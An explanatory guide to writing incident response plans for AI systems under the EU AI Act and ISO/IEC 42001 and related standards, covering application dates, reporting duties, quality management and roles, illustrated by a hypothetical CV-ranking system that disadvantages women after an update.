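# Incident response planning for deployed AI systems under the EU AI Act and ISO standards

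## What counts as an AI incident, who must act and when the rules apply

An incident response plan sets out how an organisation will notice that a system in use has caused or may cause harm, stop the harm, report it, find the cause and return the system to service. Organisations have long kept such plans for computer outages and security breaches. In Europe, binding law and voluntary standards now shape the plans for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes stricter duties for systems that pose greater risks. The standards are published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and cover management systems, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to set objectives and check that it meets them.

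In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but not the two articles on monitoring and incident reporting. Anyone writing an incident response plan in late 2026 has to separate the duties that have formally taken effect but don't yet bind anyone from those that already do.

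### How AI incidents differ from other failures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or use leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use, which differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. The AI Act does not define "incident" on its own. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is "serious" only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed there. This excludes near misses, so a plan that records only what the law makes reportable would miss the chance to learn from events that caused no harm. Mature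 high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

An AI system can do harm without an outage or a security breach. "Nudification" apps, for example, turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. When the app returns the requested image, a monitor that tracks uptime would log a successful request, but the person pictured suffers what the European Union's amending regulation describes as sexual violence and abuse. A new EU prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers providers who intend such output and those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate it without adequate safeguards.

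The same request can also produce different outputs, so if an engineer repeats one that went wrong and gets a good answer, that single result proves very little.

Some errors are visible only in aggregate. For example, a hypothetical Irish company first sells a CV-ranking system in January 2028, to 40 employers in Ireland, Germany and Spain. The system handles 20,000 applications a week, half of them from women, and shortlists 20% of each sex. After an update in February, the rate for women falls to 17%, so 1,700 women a week are shortlisted instead of 2,000. The company becomes aware of the fall on Monday 6 March 2028. No single rejection looks wrong, because the system already rejected 80% of women before the update.

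A single employer would not easily notice the drop either. If the 40 employers receive equal shares, each gets 250 applications from women a week and would see 42 or 43 of them shortlisted instead of 50. Chance alone moves that number by about six in a typical week (one standard deviation, treating applications as independent). But the company sees all 10,000 applications from women, and the number shortlisted falls by 300, while chance typically moves that total by only about 40.

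Finally, the cause may be far removed from the harm. A supplier may have changed a model on which the product depends. An employer may have used the ranking for jobs it was never meant to cover, or applicants may have begun to write their CVs differently, so that they no longer resemble the training data. Warning signs are also scattered across cloud providers, developers and the firms that build on their models, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all of them. They also cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Cloud engineers know what normal service looks like. Automated monitors may well catch less when the problem is a skewed shortlist, unless someone has configured them to compare results for men and women.

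### Who must act, and for which systems

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. In the example, the Irish company is the provider and the 40 employers are deployers. The provider has most of the duties that matter after an incident, but it often depends on deployers to tell it what happened.

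A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then cooperate with the new one, including by telling it about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models, tools and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information, technical access and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

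Each Member State has one or more market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems on its market and receive most serious-incident reports. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, since the amendment, a wider group of AI systems. With some exceptions, it has sole authority over a system when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office will send their serious-incident reports there instead of to a national authority. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when their mandate requires it. They might request it after a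 fall in the shortlisting of women, for example.

Not all of these authorities were in place in 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July account by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their single point of contact. Ireland had done so, and Spain's entry awaited a final national decision. Germany is not among the countries it names. A provider that sells in all three should check the addresses again before it needs them.

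What each actor must do depends on the category of system or model. A model is a component: it becomes an AI system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sorts systems into four levels of risk. The Act prohibits some practices outright, regulates high-risk systems closely, imposes transparency rules on others such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely alone. A high-risk AI system gets that status by one of two routes:

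- Annex I covers products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices, where the AI is a safety component or is itself the product and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.
- Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them education, law enforcement and recruitment. A provider may conclude that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk and so escapes the category, but it must document that assessment before the system goes on the market.

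The CV-ranking system is high-risk under Annex III. General-purpose AI models with systemic risk are a separate category of very capable models whose providers have extra duties under Article 55, including incident reporting. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

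### The stages of response

Whatever the category, the work after an incident follows roughly the same order:

1. Preparation. The organisation assigns roles, sets severity levels and agrees with suppliers and customers who will tell whom.
2. Detection. Tests before release establish what normal performance looks like, and monitoring in use looks for departures from it.
3. Assessment. Staff decide whether they face an incident, a near miss or a serious incident in the legal sense.
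4. Containment. The first measures stop the harm from continuing or spreading, before anyone knows the cause, while staff preserve the evidence.
5. Reporting. The organisation informs the authorities and, where appropriate, the people affected.
6. Investigation and correction. Staff find the cause, remove it and test the result.
7. Return to service, under closer watch than before.
8. Rehearsal and review. The organisation practises the plan and changes what did not work.

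In practice the stages overlap. The legal time limits for a report run from the awareness date, the day on which the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, whether or not the investigation is finished. On 6 March 2028 the Irish company could go back to its January version within hours without knowing why the update had hurt women's chances, and it might well have to report before it found out.

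### The dates

The AI Act applies in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the general application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the central rules on high-risk systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections classify systems as high-risk, set requirements for them and list the duties of providers and deployers. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

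| Date | What starts to apply or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, which includes Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
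| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance, with a template, on post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex I systems; deadline for the matching rules in machinery law to apply |
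| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of certain large EU databases and other large-scale IT systems on the market before 2 August 2027 |

Under the grace rule in Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte from just before publication, interprets the cut-off as depending on the system's category: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. That is the natural reading of the amended text. The Commission's question-and-answer page still gives a single cut-off of 2 August 2026, and a date of 31 December 2030 for public authorities. Neither date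 matches the amended law, which prevails.

The grace period covers a type and model of system. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, it depends on when the first unit lawfully reached the EU market, and later copies are covered as long as the design stays the same. If a rival of the Irish company had sold its first CV-ranking system in November 2027, it could go on selling that product to new employers in 2028 without meeting the high-risk rules. An update to the ranking model could end this protection, because a significant design change brings in the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment. Under recital 177 of the original Act, "significant change" is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but providers still have to judge whether each update qualifies. Those relying on the grace period would be wise to record each judgement.

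Article 111(2) limits the application of "this Regulation", not only of Chapter III, so on its wording an unchanged older system is also exempt from the monitoring and incident-reporting articles. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Irish company cannot rely on Article 111(2) because it made its first sale in January 2028, a month too late.

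The amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a handful of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to machinery law through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. These acts must reflect Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and incident reporting, among others, and apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots should therefore expect to find its monitoring and reporting duties in machinery law. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit certain duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where product law already protects people equally well, but this power does not extend to monitoring or incident reporting.

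### Articles 72 and 73: in application, but binding nobody yet

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which is the planned collection and analysis of data on how a system performs in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026 because they are in Chapter IX, outside the sections that the EU postponed. The amending regulation rewrote one paragraph of Article 72 and several parts of the article that sets the Act's application dates, but it deferred neither duty. *Sharing of information on serious incidents*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's widely used online edition of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 73.

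Providers did not have to start filing reports in August. Both articles address providers of high-risk AI systems, and a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6. That article is in Chapter III, Section 1, and apart from a paragraph on guidelines it does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so neither duty binds any provider before then.

The Commission has taken this view of the general problem, though without naming Articles 72 and 73. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for a Council working group, explains that no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply. It adds that duties elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86 on the right to an explanation of individual decisions, may formally apply but have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. The slides date from December 2025, do not bind courts, and concern the proposal,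 which handled the dates differently from the final law. Still, the argument rests on the Act's structure, which the final text kept, and it also fits Articles 72 and 73. A contrary reading would have to treat Annex III as classifying systems without Article 6, and would defeat the purpose of the delay.

Official pages written since the amendment do little to clear this up. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the two high-risk dates but has no entry for Articles 72 or 73. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 as the date from which the reporting duty will apply. This is a loose statement of the law, but sound advice on when to be ready.

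The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, for consultation in September 2025. The final version had not appeared by July 2026, and the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still drafts then. Providers can use these texts to prepare, but they are not settled law.

Articles 72 and 73 are already in application, so on 2 December 2027 they will bind the providers of every Annex III system that the grace rule does not protect, with no running-in period for monitoring or reporting. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due only three months earlier, so a provider that waits for it will have little time to prepare. A company that sells both recruitment software and AI-based medical devices needs two start dates in its plan, eight months apart. The AI Act leaves data protection law and the powers of equality bodies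 in place, and these apply before either date. For example, an employer whose software disadvantaged women in December 2026 could already face questions under both.

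## What the ISO standards require and how far they meet the AI Act

A provider that wants to be ready by December 2027 can build its procedures on ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI that ISO/IEC (2023) published in December 2023. The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner for information technology standards. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies against the standard and certify those that meet it. A certified company will already have many parts of an incident response plan, but the standard contains no response procedure, and the certificate has no legal effect under the AI Act. A European standard, EN 18286, has had legal effect under the Act since October 2026.

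### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so the Irish company and its 40 employers could all adopt it. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* notes that German employers can now read it in their own language. The requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, form a cycle. The organisation works out which laws, contracts and people matter to its AI work and decides which activities the management system will cover (clause 4). Top management adopts a policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). Staff assess the risks, choose how to treat them and consider how the AI could affect individuals and society (clause 6), for which they need resources, skills and documents (clause 7). The organisation then operates, evaluates and improves the system (clauses 8 to 10), and uses the results in the next round of planning.

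ISO's other management-system standards use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a company with an information security certificate can add AI to its existing audits and reviews. ISO calls this shared format the "harmonized structure", which is unrelated to the EU's harmonised standards.

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check. The organisation compares its own controls with the list and records the result in a statement of applicability. It may leave out a control if it justifies the omission, for example because its risk assessment shows no need for the control and no outside rule requires it. The Irish company would struggle to justify leaving out the control on incident communication, because the AI Act will require the company to tell employers about certain problems. The certificate does not show which controls were left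 out, so customers should also ask for the statement.

### Operation, evaluation and correction

Under clause 8.1, the organisation must set criteria for its processes, control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. It must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur (8.2), carry out its risk treatment plan (8.3) and repeat its assessment of effects on people (8.4). In the example, the February update was a planned change. If the company classed it as significant, the risk assessment under clause 8.2 was a chance for staff to compare results for men and women before the update reached employers.

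Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when to measure it, and when to analyse the results. The organisation chooses its own measures, so it could comply without ever comparing results for men and women, unless its risk assessment had listed discrimination. Internal audits (9.2) and management reviews (9.3) check whether the management system works as planned.

Clause 10.2 comes closest to an incident procedure. It applies to a nonconformity, which in ISO standards means the failure to meet a requirement. The organisation must:

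1. react, by controlling and correcting the nonconformity and dealing with its consequences;
2. review what happened, determine the cause and look for similar cases elsewhere;
3. take whatever action is needed to remove the cause;
4. check whether that action worked, and change the management system if necessary.

It must also keep records of the nonconformity, the action and the result.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, which is different from an AI incident. A missed internal audit, for example, is a nonconformity that may harm nobody. The fall from 20% to 17% is a nonconformity only if it breaches a requirement. Equality law may supply one, since ISO's definition of a requirement includes legal obligations, but staff would need a lawyer to tell them whether it does. The company would do better to set its own limit in advance, such as a maximum gap of one percentage point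 between the rates for men and women. Exceeding that limit would trigger clause 10.2 without any debate about discrimination law.

The ISO standards and the AI Act also define "corrective action" differently. In ISO standards it means removing the cause of a nonconformity, so returning to the January version on 6 March would be a correction, and the corrective action would come later. In the AI Act, it also includes withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system. If a plan doesn't specify which meaning applies, staff may close a case too early.

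### The controls that matter in an incident

Eight of the 38 controls bear directly on incidents:

- A.3.3 (reporting of concerns) requires a process for raising concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous channels and protection from reprisals. A data scientist who suspects that an update harms women needs somewhere to go other than the manager who approved it.
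- A.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) requires the organisation to define what it needs to keep the system running, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- A.6.2.8 (event logs) requires logging at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording outputs outside the intended range, but a rejected CV is a perfectly ordinary output. The Irish company would have to log every ranking to be able to reconstruct the fall.
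- A.8.3 (external reporting) has a misleading title. It concerns reports that come in from outside, such as a complaint from a rejected applicant, and not reports to an authority.
- A.8.4 (communication of incidents) requires a plan for telling users of the system about incidents. The users here are the employers' recruiters, so the control does not extend to applicants.
- A.10.2 to A.10.4 (responsibilities, suppliers and customers) require the organisation to settle who does what across the supply chain, check that what it buys fits its own approach to AI, and take account of its customers' needs. The Irish company could use them to agree that employers will report odd-looking shortlists.

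A table by NIST, the US standards institute, confirms this numbering. It matches the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST's own risk framework and uses the prefix B instead of A, because the guidance in Annex B mirrors the controls in Annex A. The table contains errors, though. One row labels B.2.2 "Customers", while others correctly label it "AI policy", so it is safer to copy control numbers for a plan from the standard itself.

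### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no deadline for reporting incidents, no scale for grading their severity and no response procedure. A company therefore has to decide for itself who may switch a system off at night, whom that person must call and what evidence to save first. According to the guidance on A.8.4, which the British consultancy AvISO reproduces, laws and contracts may specify which incidents to communicate, how fast, to which authorities and in what detail.

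The omission is deliberate. ISO/IEC explains in the standard's introduction that it avoids specific guidance on management processes and that organisations can draw on other standards and their own experience. NIST's table illustrates how much this leaves to the organisation. NIST's framework expects contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI systems or data from third parties, but the nearest matches in ISO/IEC 42001, the controls on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers, do not require them.

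Three other standards fill much of this gap, and ISO/IEC 27035 is the most useful of them for writing the procedure itself. It divides the handling of information security incidents into five phases: plan and prepare, detect and report, assess and decide, respond, and learn lessons. Part 1 (2023) explains the process, and Part 2 (2023) covers planning, with sample report forms and examples of how to grade an incident. Part 3 (2020) covers technical response, and Part 4 (2024) covers coordination between organisations. The whole standard is guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it.

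Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the standard for information security management. Its Annex A has controls on planning for incidents (A.5.24), deciding whether an event is an incident (A.5.25), responding according to documented procedures (A.5.26), learning from incidents (A.5.27), collecting evidence (A.5.28) and giving staff a way to report events (A.6.8). A software company that already holds this certificate has an on-call team and an incident log, and has little reason to create separate ones for AI. AvISO's text likewise allows companies to handle AI incidents through their wider incident process, provided that staff know the requirements specific to AI.

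The weak point is what counts as an incident. ISO defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A security team looking for intruders will probably not treat a skewed ranking as a loss of integrity unless prompted, though the term could be stretched to cover it. The Irish company should therefore define an incident to include harm to people, including unequal treatment.

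ISO 22301:2019 covers business continuity, which means continuing to deliver products and services during a disruption. The organisation works out how long it could tolerate losing each activity, sets a target time for recovery, writes plans and practises them. The disruption may come from the company having to switch off the AI system. Each employer receives about 500 applications a week, and a recruiter would need almost 17 hours to read them at two minutes each. An employer that has not planned for those hours will press the provider to leave a faulty system running.

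ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a plan should state which edition it follows, and its owner should check ISO's catalogue at each review of the plan.

### Article 17: the provider's quality management system

Article 17 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, to run a documented quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. An auditor who finds a gap under ISO/IEC 42001 can withhold a certificate, whereas a breach of Article 17 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms.

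The article lists 13 elements, lettered (a) to (m). Point (h) requires the provider to set up and maintain post-market monitoring in accordance with Article 72, and point (i) requires procedures for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. Several other points support them:

- Point (a) includes procedures for managing modifications, which would cover the February update.
- Point (d) covers tests before, during and after development, and how often the provider carries them out.
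- Point (j) deals with communication with authorities, customers and others.
- Point (k) deals with records.
- Point (m) requires a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff.

Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. They must still meet the article's requirements for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting, which shows how much weight the Act gives to incidents.

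A manufacturer that already runs a quality management system under product law, such as a maker of medical devices, may add the AI elements to that system. The European Union confirmed this in July 2026, and the recitals of the amending regulation call for Commission guidelines on the subject by 1 August 2027.

### Smaller firms

The same amendment eased Article 17 for smaller providers. Article 17(2) now specifically mentions small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps among the providers whose quality management should be proportionate to their size. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and stays under higher financial ceilings.

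Under Article 63(1), SMEs, but not small mid-caps, may also comply with certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. The original Act offered this only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. An SME qualifies only if it has no partner or linked enterprises, which broadly excludes a company if another business owns a quarter or more of it. EU law makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital companies, so a start-up with outside funding may still qualify, depending on its shareholders.

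The Commission still has to issue guidelines specifying which elements a firm may simplify, and the amendment sets no deadline for them. The guidelines will not reduce the substance of the monitoring and incident reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73, because Article 63(2), which the amendment left unchanged, keeps those duties fully in place. If the Irish company qualifies, it might manage with a procedure of a few pages and one person in several roles, but it will have the same reporting deadlines as a multinational.

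### EN 18286, the European standard for Article 17

In May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for it. One result was CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an October 2025 draft on quality management "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". National standards bodies approved the text in a vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026). Many articles still use the old name, in which "pr" marks a draft.

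EN 18286:2026 became the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems when the EU's Official Journal cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but providers who follow one cited in the Official Journal have a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, so an authority that thinks a provider doesn't comply has to show it.

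The presumption of conformity applies only once a standard is cited, not when it is published. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the presumption on 23 July, almost three months too early. BSI is the UK's national standards body and sells the British edition.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. The standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. It covers a system's whole life cycle, as well as risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The consumer organisation ANEC helped draft the standard and supports it because it expects processes that outsiders can verify.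 The 2025 draft defined terms from both the AI Act and management systems, which should reduce confusion over terms such as "corrective action".

The presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers, and its reach is less clear than the publicity suggests. Harmonised standards normally have an Annex ZA that matches their clauses to the law, so a provider can check there whether the standard covers points (h) and (i) of Article 17. Following a good reporting procedure does not excuse a late report, because Article 73 imposes a separate duty.

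Article 40(1), which creates the presumption of conformity, refers to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3, so Article 40(1), read literally, gives no presumption for it. The new text in Article 40(2) implies that standards can support a presumption for both sections, and the Commission evidently took that view when it cited EN 18286. Authorities will probably read the Act the same way, although no court will need to decide the question before Article 17 binds anyone.

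The companion standards are not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), logging (prEN 18229-1) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) were in public consultation. Drafts on bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284) were due to follow in September. The CV-ranking company cannot yet rely on the logging and bias standards, the two it will need most.

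The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Her request does not change the status of EN 18286, but it raises a fair question about private organisations writing texts that can shift the burden of argument in a legal dispute.

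### Matching the stages to the law and the standards

In the table, ISO numbers without a prefix refer to ISO/IEC 42001. Article 12 of the AI Act covers logging, Article 20 the provider's corrective action and Article 26 the duties of deployers.

| Stage | AI Act | ISO standards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 17(1)(i), (j), (m); 25(4) | 5.3, A.3.2, A.10.2 to A.10.4; 27001 A.5.24 | No severity scale in the Act or ISO/IEC 42001 |
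| Detection | 12, 26(5), 72 | 9.1, A.3.3, A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.3; 27001 A.6.8 | No thresholds for raising the alarm |
| Assessment | 3(49) | 27001 A.5.25 | No ISO test for a serious incident; near misses fall outside the Act's definition |
| Containment | 20(1), 26(5), 73(6) | 10.2; 27001 A.5.26 and A.5.28; 22301 8.4 | ISO/IEC 42001 has no rule on who may stop a system or how to keep evidence |
| Reporting | 20(2), 26(5), 73(2) to (5) | A.8.4, A.8.5 | No ISO deadlines |
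| Investigation and correction | 20(1), 73(6) | 10.2; 27001 A.5.27 | No prescribed method for finding the cause |
| Return to service | 17(1)(a) and (d), 43(4) | 8.1, 8.2, 8.4, A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5; 22301 8.4.5 | No pass mark for restarting |
| Rehearsal and review | 9(2)(c), 72 | 9.2, 9.3, 10.1; 22301 8.5 | Neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 expressly requires an exercise |

A company can settle most of these gaps by its own judgement, but a team that followed only clause 10.2 on containment could break the law. The clause requires staff to control and correct the problem, and an engineer might do so by overwriting the faulty model within the hour. Article 73(6) forbids the provider to investigate in ways that alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. The plan should include that restriction in the engineers' instructions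 rather than in a legal appendix.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

The certificate gives no presumption of conformity because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explained in 2024 that the presumption depends on publication of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's commentary on the draft, the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act's final text. The EU therefore left it out of its harmonisation work.

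The two texts also differ in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to consider consequences for individuals and societies, but management decides how much of that risk is tolerable. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it sets requirements that a provider cannot waive. A board that accepted a three-point gap between men and women, and documented its reasons, might therefore keep its ISO certificate and still face scrutiny from an equality body.

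The case for the certificate is mostly practical. Responsibilities, records, audits and supplier checks take months to establish, and Article 17 requires much the same things. ISO/IEC presents the standard as a way for an organisation to produce evidence of responsibility and accountability, which matters to customers who cannot inspect the system themselves. For recruitment software, the AI Act lets the provider check its own quality management system before sale, so a certification auditor may be the only independent person to look at the incident process before something goes wrong. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems.

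Sceptics reply that the auditor examines the organisation and not the product. In the medical device industry, for example, French inspectors discovered in 2010 that the company PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved its quality system. PIP had deceived its auditors, so the case does not prove that audits are useless, but it does show that a company can sell a dangerous product for years while its quality system is approved. The client also pays for the audit and decides which parts of the organisation it covers. A company could certify its development team and leave out customer support, which hears first about strange shortlists.

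The sceptics are right about the law and that a certificate is weak evidence about any particular system. It is better evidence that the company keeps records and follows up on problems, which is useful at the start of an incident. A company that already holds a certificate should keep it and check its procedures against EN 18286 and points (h) and (i) of Article 17. A provider of high-risk systems starting from nothing in late 2026 should begin with EN 18286 and add ISO/IEC 42001 if its customers ask for it.

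## Writing the plan: scope, roles, severity levels and contracts

Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes a layout for an incident response plan, so an organisation has to design its own or borrow one from cybersecurity. Two voluntary frameworks are useful starting points. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, mainly covers policy, roles and priorities. It leaves step-by-step procedures to other documents because the details change too often for a single guide. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published the more detailed *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which deals only with AI. It includes a table of roles, lists of evidence to keep and sample procedures that can be partly automated.

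Neither framework fits the CV-ranking case well. Nelson and colleagues cover only cybersecurity events, and all their examples of incidents involve an attacker. The coalition lists algorithmic bias and declining accuracy as AI incidents, but its six sample procedures all concern attacks, and its plan covers only language models and the systems built on them. The Irish company can take the structure of its plan from either framework, but it will have to write its own definition of an incident and its own procedure for handling unequal treatment.

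### Scope and inventory

The plan opens with a page that lists the systems and staff it covers, defines an incident and names the manager who approved the plan. The definition should include harm to people and near misses, and explain how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe an open problem of whether harm spread over many deployments of one model is one incident or many. For response, counting one incident per suspected cause works best. The February update would then be a single incident with 40 affected customers. Treating it as 40 separate support tickets would hide the pattern.

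Next comes an inventory, with an entry for each system that records:

- the version in use, the date of the last change and the last version known to work;
- the models, data and services inside it, with their suppliers;
- the customers who use it, in which countries and for what purpose;
- its category under the AI Act and the authority that supervises it;
- the person responsible for it, and what customers can do if it stops.

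On 6 March 2028, staff would need to know within minutes which employers had received the February version and whether the January version would still run. A spreadsheet updated by hand will probably be wrong after the first busy month, so Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories that update automatically, including those of suppliers' services.

Staff also need to know what the supervising authority may demand. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can order a company under its supervision to explain its system and keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance.

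### Roles and the authority to stop

A workable plan names an incident lead, who coordinates and decides, and a technical lead, who investigates. It also names a lawyer or compliance officer, someone to talk to customers and a senior manager. Everyone on the list needs a deputy with the same passwords and powers. In a small firm one person may hold several of these roles, but the incident lead should not also be the engineer trying to repair the model, because one person would not have time for both jobs.

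The plan must specify who may stop a system without asking for approval. According to Nelson and colleagues, senior leaders may keep the decision on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service, but the policy should state which roles have that power. The Coalition for Secure AI instead makes an "incident commander" accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries out the order, and the legal department is consulted.

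The coalition's arrangement is better for AI systems that affect people, with one change. The plan should let the incident lead stop a system first and tell the legal department afterwards, because a lawyer may not answer the phone at night. Restarting the system can wait for a senior manager's approval. The plan should also promise that nobody will be penalised for stopping a system in good faith. Otherwise, the person on call at night has good reason to wait until the office opens.

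The person who checks whether the plan works should not be the person who runs it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a voluntary code under which providers of general-purpose models allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Irish company could use the same division. The board could take on risk oversight, the head of product could take on risk ownership, and the data science team could handle support and monitoring. A manager from another department or an outside auditor could provide assurance.

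Each of the 40 employers needs a plan too, though one page may be enough. It should name who takes the provider's call, who may decide to stop using the rankings and who will read the applications instead. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to ignore the ranking does not have that authority.

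### Channels for concerns and contact lists

People notice many failures that monitors miss, so the plan needs a way for them to report these failures. The law already partly covers reports by staff, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. These deadlines are too long when a system is still doing harm, so the plan should add an urgent route to the person on call, with the same protection from reprisals.

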